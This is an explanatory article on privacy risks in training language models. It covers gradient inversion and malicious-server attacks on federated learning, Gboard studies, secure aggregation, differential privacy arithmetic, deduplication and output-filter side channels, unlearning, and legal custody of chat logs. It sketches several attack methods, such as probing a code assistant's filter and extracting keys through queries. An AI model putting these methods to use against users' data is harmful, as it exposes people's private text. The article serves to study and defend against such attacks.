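With Llama 2 7B, whose lists have 4,096 numbers, the attack recovered more than 97 per cent of the words from batches of 128 short texts, mostly in the right order. With a small version of GPT-2, whose lists have 768 numbers, it recovered at most 30 per cent from batches of that size. Larger models are therefore more exposed to this attack. When the device trained for ten passes before reporting, as in federated averaging, the attack still recovered about 95 per cent of the words in 16 sentences from film reviews.

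Images look safer, at least from a server that observes updates without interfering with training. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025), the attacker had to reconstruct only one image per update and knew its correct label. Even so, only one of five modern image classifiers gave a partly recognizable reconstruction. Three object detectors, which locate things such as pedestrians in a video frame, all resisted the attack when the devices trained them in the usual way. Small design choices mattered a great deal, and changing only the order of operations inside a network was enough to make a successful attack fail.

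Valadi and colleagues left out text, dishonest servers and attackers who already have a model of what the images probably look like. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, so they have a stake in the result. However, the team built a stronger attack than earlier researchers had used, and it still failed.

They also describe a real project affected by this risk, in which two Swedish healthcare providers had used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the weights might contain sensitive information and that an attack, though difficult, could let one participant reconstruct another's data. The project did not continue. The regulator has since become more favourable to federated learning, as long as organizations assess the risks properly.

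### Large models and adapters

Few devices can retrain a model with billions of weights, so developers often freeze the model and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights like those in LoRA. Each device then sends far fewer numbers, and many researchers expected this to make it harder for an attacker to reconstruct the user's data.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, tested this with adapters placed between a model's layers, including one directly after the step that turns tokens into numbers. They divided the weight gradients by the bias gradients, as in the example above, to find which words the device had trained on, then assembled those words into sentences that fitted the gradients of a later adapter. With Qwen2.5-7B, they recovered essentially all the text in batches of 128 from three collections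 of short sentences. With GPT-2 Large, they did equally well on one collection but recovered nothing from the other two at batch sizes of 64 and above.

The width of the adapter limits how many different tokens an attacker can recover, so a narrower adapter gives some protection. Chen and colleagues used a fairly wide adapter in their main tests, half the width of the model. They also tried a defence that Zhu and colleagues had recommended in 2019, which sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero. With 90 per cent of the entries set to zero, the attack still scored 60 to 65 per cent.

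For image models, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) likewise describes a weaker signal from LoRA, and proposes compensating with a generator trained on similar pictures. Petrov and colleagues recovered about 95 per cent of the words from LoRA updates, but they used an unusually large adapter. Their test works only if the batch has fewer tokens than the adapter's rank, which is a measure of its size. The rank is often 64 or less. A dishonest server can get round this limit.

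### Servers that alter the model

The server chooses the model that the devices train, so a dishonest server can design one that reveals more. In the example with two users, averaging failed to hide Mara's input when the other user's input left the unit off. In 2022 Liam Fowl and colleagues showed how a server could cause this on purpose. They added a layer whose units switch on at different levels of a simple measurement, such as the average brightness of an image.

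Suppose three images have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. One unit switches on above 0.4 and responds to the second and third images. Another switches on above 0.6 and responds only to the third. If the server has given both units the same influence on the model's output, subtracting the gradients of the 0.6 unit from those of the 0.4 unit leaves only the second image's contribution. Dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient then recovers that image. With enough units, most images are alone between two neighbouring thresholds.

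The trick also works on combined updates. *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, by Suliman, Leith and Halimi, cites later versions that recovered up to 80 per cent of the data from the combined updates of 100 devices, and a similar share from those of up to 1,000 devices.

In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) applied the idea to LoRA. They altered the frozen model so that it passed each token through unchanged, and set up the adapter so that each column of its gradient picked up the token at one position. An adapter of rank 4 could expose four tokens in each layer, so they used four layers to cover texts of 16 tokens. They recovered 98 to almost 100 per cent of the tokens from batches of 8 such texts, and 42 to 52 per cent from batches of 64.

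A model altered like this is useless for its ordinary task, but Sami and colleagues argue that the attack could still go unnoticed, because phones tend to train at night with nobody watching and the server needs only one round. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a statistical check that a device can run on the weights before it starts training, and argues that with such checks these attacks are no serious threat to practical systems. That seems right for a hospital, which can inspect a model before it trains on patient records. It is less convincing for a phone keyboard, because the company that runs the server usually writes the app that would do the checking.

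### What other participants can learn

Every participant receives the new weights after each round. By comparing them with the previous weights, a participant can calculate the average update, and he also knows his own. With c participants, simple arithmetic gives him the average for everyone else:

average of the others = (c × overall average − own update) ÷ (c − 1)

In 2019 Luca Melis and colleagues used model updates to infer facts about participants' data that had nothing to do with the model's task. For example, when several people jointly trained a model to classify faces by gender, one of them could tell when a particular person first appeared in someone else's photos. The attacker computes updates from his own photos with and without some feature, trains a second model to tell the two kinds of update apart, and runs it on the other participants' updates.

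*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) goes further and demonstrates an attack that recovers whole sentences. In many language models, the gradient for the token embedding table is zero except in the rows for tokens that the participants used, so the attacker can tell which tokens those were. The attacker builds candidate sentences from them, calculates the gradient each sentence would have produced, and checks whether the average gradient contains it. Subtracting the contribution of each confirmed sentence makes the remaining ones easier to find.

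In one test, four other participants each contributed 32 sentences from film reviews. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 51 of the 128 in the first pass and another 49 after repeated subtraction, with no false ones. But with 512 sentences they recovered just over 40 per cent, and with passages of 96 tokens a third of the sentences they accepted were wrong. As the combined text grew further, they recovered almost nothing. The attack works fully on only one family of model designs. It is a much greater concern for five hospitals training a model together than for the users of a keyboard whose maker averages updates from thousands of phones.

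### Google's keyboard

Google's Gboard is the best-documented commercial example of federated learning. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) extracted the keyboard's next-word model from the app and tested what a server could learn from one phone's update.

The model had a dictionary of 9,502 words. Its last layer has a bias for each of them, and at each position in the text the gradient for a word's bias is

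probability the model gave the word − 1, if the user typed it

probability the model gave the word, if the user typed something else

If the model gave "cat" a probability of 3 per cent and Mara typed it, the gradient for "cat" is −0.97. If it gave "dog" 2 per cent at the same point, the gradient for "dog" is +0.02. The phone adds up each word's gradients over all her text. A word's total can be negative only if Mara typed it at least once, so the server can find most of her words by looking for negative totals.

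To recover the word order, Suliman and Leith gave the updated model one of the recovered words and had it continue, using only the other recovered words. They kept the sentences that had become much more probable since the phone trained on its text. They tried this on sets of 16 to 256 four-word sentences from a public collection of American text messages. Word recovery was high throughout, limited mainly by words missing from the dictionary. The reconstructed sentences were more accurate when the phone had made more passes over its data, though reconstruction sometimes worked well after a single pass.

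Suliman and Leith did not intercept any real user's update, and their attack assumes that the server can see each phone's update separately. The model also gives some protection by replacing any word outside its dictionary with a general marker, which removes names and unusual words before training starts. An attacker might learn that Mara had typed "feed" and "cat", but almost certainly not her door code.

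Suliman and Leith noted that Google had acknowledged the possibility of leakage in its earliest work on federated learning, and that Gboard did not yet use secure aggregation, which hides each phone's update from the server. The next year, in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), Google engineers described bringing secure aggregation to the keyboard, along with noise that gives a formal privacy guarantee. Another Google paper, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), reported that all of Gboard's neural models for predicting the next word then had such a guarantee, and that Google would require one for future models. Secure aggregation is the more direct answer to Suliman and Leith, because companies usually add the noise on the server, after each phone's update has arrived.

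In their follow-up with Halimi, Suliman and colleagues tested whether an attacker could still recover words from an average of many phones' updates. The attacker could, as long as the model's last layer had a bias, as Gboard's did. The average still hides who typed what, so their conclusion that secure aggregation seemed to add no privacy in this case goes too far. Revealing that one of 1,000 people typed "chemotherapy" is much less harmful than revealing that Mara did. Without the bias, the attack became less effective as the number of phones grew, so removing it, a small change to the model, would have helped.

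An individual update can also reveal who sent it. In 2018 Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and colleagues showed that the way people take photos or write leaves a recognizable pattern in their updates. Someone with a few samples of a person's data can use that pattern to link an anonymous update to that person's device.

A company may not need statistics to identify who sent an update. Suliman and colleagues monitored the traffic from a Pixel phone and found that Gboard's reports about its training sessions carried the phone's Android ID, along with other identifiers. Some responses to the server bypassed aggregation. The server also decided which group of devices each phone would train with, and it received enough information to choose groups by individual user. The researchers showed that Google could have identified participants or singled them out, but not that it did.

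### Secure aggregation and trusted hardware

In secure aggregation, pairs of phones hide their updates behind random numbers that cancel out. Suppose Mara's phone needs to report a change of 5 to some weight, and Tomas's a change of 2. The phones agree on a secret random number, say 73. Mara's phone adds it and sends 78, and Tomas's subtracts it and sends −71. The server adds these to get the correct total, 7, but cannot work out what either phone contributed. In practice, each phone does this with many others. The arithmetic also wraps round at a fixed maximum, like a clock, so that a masked value reveals nothing about the original. Phones give each other pieces of their secrets in case one loses its connection partway through.

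Secure aggregation stops an honest but curious server from studying Mara's individual update. It does not hide the total, and with only a few participants, Shrikanth and colleagues' attack could recover sentences from the total. It also does not stop a server that cheats. The phones need a way to check each other's identity, and the company that runs the server often runs the identity system too. That company could invent 999 phones that all report zero, so that the total for 1,000 phones would be Mara's update. Dario Pasquini and colleagues published another attack in 2021, in which the server sends different models to different phones, chosen so that only the target's update contributes to the total.

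Another approach uses trusted hardware. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. The processor signs a statement identifying the program, and the phone encrypts its update so that only that program can open it. The program could average the updates, add noise and release nothing else. Zhang and colleagues expected such hardware to play a larger part in Gboard as Google added features based on generative AI. Users have to trust the chip's maker, and someone independent has to read the program to check that it is harmless, because the signature only proves which program is running. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into sealed areas of this kind, sometimes with physical access to the machine.

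| Method | What it hides | From whom | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging alone | Raw data | The server | The server does not try to reconstruct data from individual updates |
| Secure aggregation | Individual updates | The server | The other phones are real, and the model and app are honest |
| Trusted hardware | Updates during processing | Whoever runs the server | The chip is secure, and the program on it is harmless |

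Suliman and colleagues question whether federated learning is worth the effort. They argue that if users must trust the company anyway, it could collect the raw text, train on it in temporary memory and delete it immediately, with much the same privacy. But outsiders can monitor what leaves a phone, as Suliman and colleagues did, whereas almost nobody outside a company can confirm that it has deleted something. The difference may also matter legally, if a company that never receives the raw text is not its custodian.

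None of these methods changes what the finished model has learned. If 1,000 phones take part in a round and Mara's update makes a six-digit string more likely, the average update makes it more likely too, by a thousandth as much, and further rounds on her phone can add to the effect. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a post by a British government body that worked on data and AI, calls the protection of updates "input privacy" and the protection of the trained model "output privacy". A system can have input privacy without output privacy. Even if nobody saw Mara's update, anyone with the finished keyboard model could type "the code for the front door is" and see what it suggests.

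## Differential privacy and other limits on what a model can reveal

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the finished model, whatever method they use to study it. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006 as a requirement on the program that processes people's data. In fleet learning, the training program must be about equally likely to produce any given model whether or not Mara's data is in the pool. A company could then use her data and still protect her almost as well as if she had opted out.

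### A limit on an observer's change of mind

The definition uses two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, state it for any two pools that differ only in one contributor's data. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible models,

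probability with one pool ≤ e^ε × probability with the other pool + δ

Here e is about 2.718, and the probabilities come from random choices during training. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Mara's chats were in the pool, which is odds of 1 to 99. Studying the model multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. If δ is small enough to ignore, the ratio is at most e^ε. With an ε of 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.718 to 99, which is a probability of

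2.718 ÷ (2.718 + 99) ≈ 2.7%

His suspicion also cannot fall below about 0.4 per cent. With an ε of 0.1 it could rise only to 1.1 per cent, but with an ε of 8 it could reach 97 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to the door code. A stranger who makes one guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right if the model was trained without Mara's data. If her data was included with an ε of 1, his chance is at most 2.7 in a million (plus δ), however many questions he asks the model first. As *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, no later computation can weaken the guarantee unless it goes back to the original data. The limit therefore covers extraction, membership inference and attacks nobody has invented yet.

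δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and it has to be very small. A program that picked one of 1,000,000 users at random and published all their chats would satisfy the definition with an ε of 0 and a δ of one in a million. Companies therefore need a δ far below one divided by the number of users. Google has used one in ten billion for its Gboard keyboard.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

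The usual training method, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, changes ordinary training in two ways and keeps a running total of the privacy loss.

First, the program clips each contribution. It treats the gradient as an arrow and shortens any arrow longer than a fixed limit, C:

clipped gradient = gradient ÷ max(1, length ÷ C)

If the limit is 1 and Mara's note produces the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, the program divides the gradient by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8). This clipping matters most for unpredictable text such as a door code.

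Second, the program adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total for every weight. The typical size of the noise is C times a number called the noise multiplier. According to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Google used a multiplier of 7 and averaged the updates of at least 6,500 phones in each round. The noise on each weight was therefore typically seven times the most that any one phone could add. Dividing the total by 6,500 reduced this noise to about a thousandth of C, so a change shared by thousands of phones could still show in the average, while the noise would hide a change from Mara's phone alone.

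The program also has to account for repeated use of the data, because every noisy update reveals a little more. If 100 updates each had an ε of 0.1, simple addition would give a total of 10. More careful methods give lower totals, partly because a randomly chosen batch leaves out most contributors. But Google cannot choose phones at random, since they train only while charging and on a suitable connection. Gboard uses a method that adds noise to the running total of all updates, and a timer on each phone limits how often that phone can take part.

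### One record or one person

The privacy unit is whatever the two pools in the definition differ by. In much research on language models it is a single record, such as one conversation. If a guarantee holds for one record with an ε of 0.5, the simplest rule for Mara's 40 records is to multiply:

40 × 0.5 = 20

With an ε of 20, the observer's odds could grow by a factor of about 485 million, turning his 1 per cent suspicion into near certainty. For k records, the general rule also multiplies δ by (e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1), which is about 750 million here. A δ of one in ten billion for each record would therefore become 7.5 per cent for Mara. Fleet learning needs guarantees for each user rather than only for each record.

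Per-record guarantees also give weaker protection to people who contribute more records. In the Enron email dataset that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had written two emails and the most prolific 5,049. The heaviest users of a chat assistant, who probably have the most to lose, would get the weakest protection.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) examines the two main ways a company can protect whole users. The company can cap the number of records from each user, train on individual records and add enough noise to cover everything one user contributed. Or it can pick a batch of users, average each user's gradients and clip the averages. For the first method, Charles and colleagues proved a tighter bound, in which ε grows almost in proportion to the number of records per user, rather than exponentially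 as in general-purpose bounds. The tighter bound lets a company add much less noise, but it would not turn a weak guarantee for Mara's 40 records into a strong one.

In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (2025), Ganesh and Charles compared sampling users with sampling individual records during training, and reported that sampling users usually worked better. They fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on news articles and on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and both methods improved on the original model. The cap on records per user mattered a lot, because a high cap requires more noise and a low one discards data. For the method that samples individual records, setting the cap at the median number of records per user worked well.

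Some recent methods for learning from feedback protect much less than all of a user's data. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* protects a single preference annotation, which is one person's choice between two answers. That would hide whether Mara preferred the friendlier version of her note, but not the text of the note. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects each prompt separately, so a user with many prompts would have a weaker guarantee than the one stated for a single prompt.

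### Guarantees in commercial use

Gboard's privacy guarantees cover everything one phone contributes, so for people with a single device they are per-user guarantees. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* dates the keyboard's first trials of federated learning to 2017 and its first formal guarantees to 2022. Xu and Zhang (2025) reported in *Synthetic and federated* that by July 2025 all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data had formal guarantees.

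Google usually states Gboard's guarantees in another measure, zCDP, written ρ. A standard formula converts it:

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1 ÷ δ))

This method gives a slightly higher ε than the best available methods. The table uses it for the 2026 Gboard model, with the same δ as for the earlier models. The last column ignores δ.

| Model | Privacy unit | ε | δ | Highest level a 1% suspicion could reach |
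|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard word-ranking models for seven languages and regions (2023) | One device | 5.13 to 9.56 | 1 in 10 billion | 63% to 99% |
| Gboard English model (2026) | One device | About 4.7 | 1 in 10 billion | 52% |
| VaultGemma (2025) | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | 2.0 | 1.1 in 10 billion | 7% |

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system that produced the 2026 model. Phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates themselves, and only approved programs running in trusted hardware can read that data. All the data arrives before training starts, so the program can space each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, no phone's data appeared more than 3 times, compared with up to 8 under the old system. In a test with 3.5 million devices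 in each group, the new model did about as well as the existing one on typing speed and corrections. Its ρ was 0.215, down from 0.641, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

VaultGemma, a Google model with 1 billion weights, has the lowest ε in the table, but its guarantee covers a much narrower unit, a single sequence of roughly a few pages of text. A long document can fill several sequences. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit. By simple multiplication, a short document that appeared seven times would have an ε of 14. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes training the model from scratch on web pages, code and scientific articles, so the model is not an example of fleet learning.

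Apple tries to keep users' text out of the pool entirely. MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) describes how the company writes artificial messages and has devices compare them with real data, using differential privacy to learn only overall trends. Apple says it can then test its models on realistic examples without collecting or reading anyone's email. According to an Apple privacy notice (2026), this collection covers only people who have opted in to sharing device analytics.

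No leading chat provider appears to have published an ε, a δ and a privacy unit for training on its users' chats. Google's *Generative AI and Privacy policy recommendations* mentions differential privacy and federated learning among the techniques that help Google train AI models, but this general statement gives Gemini users no figure to check. The Gboard guarantees cover typing on the keyboard, not conversations with Gemini.

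Model size is one likely obstacle. The new Gboard system has so far trained models with up to 10 million weights, while chat assistants use vastly larger models. Xu and Zhang describe a way around this for the keyboard's proofreading feature. Google trains a small model privately on what people type, uses it to help judge which artificial examples resemble real typing, and gives those examples more weight when it fine-tunes a larger model. The larger model never trains directly on the users' text.

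### The cost in accuracy and computation

Noise makes it harder for a model to learn anything, including what users want it to learn. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on up to ten emails from each Enron sender. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, was 19.5 without differential privacy, 28.5 with an ε of 8 and 35.2 with an ε of 1. On book summaries, where the unit of privacy was a book, perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.3.

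Kandpal and colleagues warned that per-user privacy guarantees can greatly reduce performance when there are few users, because the same noise is spread over fewer people. This is a problem for companies that finish training on a few thousand chosen conversations. Noise is also a bigger problem for larger models, because training adds it to every weight.

A company can recover some accuracy by using larger batches, which make the noise smaller relative to the total but require more computation. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to balance model size, computation and privacy. Google used this approach to train VaultGemma on 2,048 specialized chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each of 100,000 updates. VaultGemma still scored 11 per cent on a test of general knowledge, against 40 per cent for a similar-sized Gemma 3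 model without a privacy guarantee. Google put its overall usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. The model's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), adds that noise makes training less stable.

*DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) still describes the gap as "substantial", even for methods that train only a small number of added weights. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for private fine-tuning and ways to manage the extra computation, so the method is at least becoming easier to use.

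Private training can also make a model more likely to state falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles from their titles. On AI topics that were new to the model, an automated check found 37.7 per cent of its claims correct after training without privacy, 33.8 per cent with an ε of 16 and 31.6 per cent with an ε of 8. The model scored 32.9 per cent before fine-tuning. The differences are small, and the drop at an ε of 16 was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged the results by topic. But human reviewers found the same pattern. Among the better articles, the source text supported 54 per cent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 per cent of the private model's.

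Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact had to appear several times before the private model learned it. This helps keep Mara's door code private, but it can also stop the model from learning a fact about a new medicine, because differential privacy treats both facts the same way.

### Large epsilons, shared secrets and raw logs

An ε of 9 allows a 1 per cent suspicion that Mara took part to become a near certainty, though this calculation assumes a very well-informed attacker, who might know every other record in the pool. Rare secrets, such as Mara's code, keep a good deal of protection even when ε is this large. At Gboard's highest ε in the table, 9.56, the chance of guessing a random six-digit code could rise from one in a million to at most 1.4 per cent. At 5.13, the limit is about 0.02 per cent.

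Models with weak or unproven guarantees may also resist known attacks. In 2020 Google engineers trained a keyboard model with clipping and noise but no formal guarantee, and used canaries to check that it had not memorized users' text. When given the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, VaultGemma did not reproduce the next 50 in any of them, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorized some. These tests are encouraging, but VaultGemma's ε is fairly small, so its result may not hold for models with weaker guarantees, and a failed attack does not rule out a better one. A company that uses a large ε is relying partly on attackers being less capable than the theory allows.

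Differential privacy gives little protection to a secret that many users share. If 50 residents have typed the code for their gate and each has a guarantee with an ε of 1, the simple rule is to multiply the two, which gives an ε of 50 for the group. The model may then learn the code as readily as any other common fact. Lena's illness is better protected if only Mara has mentioned it, because a guarantee covering all of Mara's data also covers what she wrote about other people. The protection weakens as more of Lena's friends discuss her diagnosis with the assistant.

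The guarantee also does not limit who can read the raw logs. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from posting users' images or Tesla's employees from sharing videos. Secure aggregation and trusted hardware deal with this problem. In Google's new system, the people who run the training cannot read the uploads, and outsiders can inspect the approved programs in a public log before any phone sends its data. But phones now upload encrypted training data, where they used to upload only model updates. An attacker who broke into the trusted hardware could therefore read more than before.

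### Removing names and duplicates

Most companies rely on simpler measures that reduce the risk without setting a limit on it. Removing names and numbers makes the logs and the model less revealing, but even if a filter caught all of them, Mara could still be recognizable from her cat, her habits and her way of writing. Ramesh and colleagues argue, citing several studies, that simple anonymization is not enough.

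Removing duplicates is probably the most useful of these measures, but it can also create new leaks. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) studied leaks that come from the software around a model in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. An attacker who wants to know whether a certain picture is in the pool can submit a copy with the wrong label. If the original is there, a filter that deletes all duplicates removes both. If the attacker then finds that the model did not learn the wrong label, the original was probably in the pool.

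They tested this on a standard collection of small images. At a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, the attack identified 98 per cent of the targets that were in the training data. The poisoning attack from *Truth Serum* identified at most 6.3 per cent when nobody had removed duplicates. If the filter kept one copy of each duplicate, the new attack identified only 41 per cent, because the filter sometimes kept the attacker's copy. But when the filter also looked for near-duplicates, the attacker could raise this to 90 per cent by submitting eight pictures that each resembled the target without resembling each other too closely.

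Debenedetti and colleagues also designed a version of the attack for text. Suppose an attacker knows the wording of a medical form but not the illness that a patient entered. For each possible illness, the attacker chooses a different pair of unusual phrases and submits texts that contain overlapping pieces of the completed form between them. For the correct illness, the filter removes the pieces that match the patient's form and leaves the two phrases side by side. A model trained on the filtered text will assign a high probability to the second phrase after the first, so the attacker can identify the illness by checking which pair has the highest probability.

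Differential privacy does not prevent this if the company removes duplicates before private training. Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-duplicates of one image, which the filter kept or deleted depending on whether the original was in the data. The privacy calculation for training was based on a difference of one record, but adding or removing the original changed the filtered data by 256 records. Their attack showed that the true ε for the whole system was at least 7.5 when the stated value was 1, and at least 22 when it was 3. A company can avoid this mistake by including the filter in its privacy calculation, though this is harder than calculating the guarantee for training alone.

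They still recommend removing duplicates, which seems right for most companies. If duplicates stay in, the model memorizes more from everyone whose text is repeated, whereas the attack requires an attacker who knows a lot about the target and can get his own data into the pool.

### Filters on the model's answers

A company can also check each answer before the user sees it and block anything that matches the training data. This stops ordinary users from coming across other people's text, but it makes the answers depend on the raw data as well as the weights. Differential privacy for the weights then no longer covers the whole product.

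If the filter works perfectly, any passage the assistant produces was not in the training data. An attacker can use the filter to test whether a particular passage was. He repeats the passage many times in his message, so that almost any good model would continue it, and asks for the next words. If the assistant doesn't supply them, the filter has probably blocked them because the passage was in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues used a similar test on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with such a filter, to estimate that its makers had last collected training data in October 2021.

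They then showed that a filter could reveal secrets the model had never been trained on. They put 1,000 private cryptographic keys in a simulated filter for an open model and recovered about 90 per cent of them by testing which continuations the filter blocked, using an average of roughly 340,000 queries. A company could detect or limit that many queries. But a six-digit code is far shorter than a cryptographic key, so an attacker who already knew the wording of Mara's note might need far fewer. A filter that blocked everything resembling a door code would avoid the problem, because it would not need to check the training pool, but it would also block many harmless answers.

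### Opting out and unlearning

If Mara opts out before she writes her note, and the company keeps the note out of every training run, the weights cannot leak it. Differential privacy with any ε above zero gives a weaker guarantee. But few people opt out, and the exceptions for feedback and safety reviews still apply to those who do.

Unlearning is the attempt to remove one person's influence from a trained model. The only certain method is to retrain without that person's data, which takes too much computation to do for each request. Researchers have proposed dividing the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that only one model has to be retrained when a user's data is deleted. With 20 parts, a single request takes about a twentieth of the computation. But the combined models tend to be less accurate than one model trained on all the data, and a company with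 a million users may soon receive requests that affect every part.

Methods that use less computation train the existing model a little further to make the deleted text less likely. It is hard to tell whether this removes the text or only hides it, because a proper check requires comparison with a model that never saw Mara's data. Making her code too unlikely could itself reveal it, as could comparing the new weights with the earlier ones.

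Differential privacy reduces the need for unlearning, because a small ε for each user means the model would have been much the same without Mara's chats. It does not make the company delete them from its log store or the training pool.

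## Who is the custodian of pooled data

If Mara wants the company to delete her note, or a court wants to read it, someone has to be responsible for it. Lawyers often call that party the custodian, but the word covers four roles: holding data, being able to obtain it, deciding what to use it for, and owning it. One person usually fills all four roles for a diary in a drawer, but different parties may fill them for a chat in a training pool.

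### Holding, obtaining, deciding and owning

Whoever runs the storage physically holds the data. A chat company often rents its servers from a cloud provider, which may hold Mara's note without being able to read it.

Rule 34 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one side in a lawsuit demand relevant documents in the other side's "possession, custody, or control". This includes files a company keeps on someone else's servers, because the company can get them back whenever it asks. Courts disagree about how far control extends. Some, including the federal appeals court that covers California, ask whether the company has a legal right to the documents. Federal courts in New York have also accepted a practical ability to get them.

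European law puts most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll firm does for an employer. If a processor starts using the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use. Two organizations can be joint controllers, and a controller need not hold the data. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Jehovah's Witnesses community could be a joint controller of notes its members took while preaching door to door, even if it never had access to them.

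Ownership is the least helpful of the four. Nobody owns a fact such as a door code. Mara may own the copyright in her note, and chat companies' terms usually leave users their rights in what they type, but nobody can tell from these rights where the copies are or who can read them. The National Law Review's *Chatrie + the Shrinking Third-Party Doctrine* (2026) describes Justice Neil Gorsuch's view that constitutional protection should depend partly on property law and companies' contracts. Ownership could matter more if other judges adopt that view.

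For a consumer chat account, the answers are roughly these:

| Place | Who holds it | Who can obtain it on demand | Who decides its purpose | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Mara | Mara | Mara, and the company for whatever its app does | Mara owns the phone and probably the text |
| Log store | The company or its cloud provider | The company, and Mara through her account | The company | Mara probably owns the text, the company its own records |
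| Training pool | The company and its contractors | The company | The company | Many users own parts of the text |
| Weights | The company, or anyone with a copy | The company | Whoever runs the model | The company claims them |

Mara loses influence at each step, while the company can obtain everything except what stays on her phone.

### Business accounts, pasted contracts and phones

Suppose Mara types the same note into a personal account and into her employer's business account with the same provider. Both copies could be in the same data centre. Under European law, the provider is normally the controller of the personal copy because it chooses to train on that copy. The employer is normally the controller of the business copy, and the provider is its processor. If the employer agrees to share data for training, the provider is probably a controller for that use, because it is then using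 the data for its own purpose. An American court would see less difference between the copies because the provider possesses both. The court could also order the employer to produce the business copy.

Some business customers can keep custody of their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a service for certain API customers in which prompts and answers stay on systems the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content encrypted and only the customer would have the keys. A court could order OpenAI to hand over those files, but they would be unreadable without the customer's help. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review and reporting.

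Suppose Tomas works for a consultancy and pastes a client's contract into his personal chat account to get a summary. The provider then holds a new copy, which it can train on unless Tomas has opted out, a choice the client never had. The consultancy probably owes the client a duty of confidence, but it has no account through which to delete the chat. If someone sued the consultancy and demanded the chat, a court that required a legal right to obtain documents might find that the consultancy had no control over it. A court that looked at practical ability might expect the consultancy to tell Tomas to export it. The provider and the consultancy could each be a controller of any personal data in the contract, for different purposes. Contracts marked as legal advice carry a further risk, because pasting privileged material into a chatbot may waive the protection, as Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026)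 warn in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*.

In federated learning, a company can decide how data is used without holding it. If a keyboard maker never receives what Mara types, it has no text to produce, and Rule 34 generally doesn't oblige a company to create documents it doesn't have. But the company still decides that her phone will train on her typing, and for what purpose. It could well be a controller of that text under the reasoning of the Jehovah's Witnesses case, even though it has never seen it. It may also hold personal data in the model updates, though this is less clear if secure aggregation hides each phone's update. Google's newer system is harder to classify because its servers do hold the training data, but encrypted so that its staff cannot read it.

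### Court orders for ChatGPT logs

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission, and they wanted users' chats as evidence of what ChatGPT produces. OpenAI possessed the logs, so the dispute was about whether users' privacy or deletion requests should limit what it had to keep and hand over.

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users wanted those chats gone and that many privacy laws provided for deletion. By May it still had not said whether it would save them without an order. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Judge Wang therefore ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user's request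 or a privacy law required deletion.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may be true of a few people, but the order also covered everyone who deleted chats for other reasons. Those users were not parties to the case, and Judge Wang denied one user's request to join it and object.

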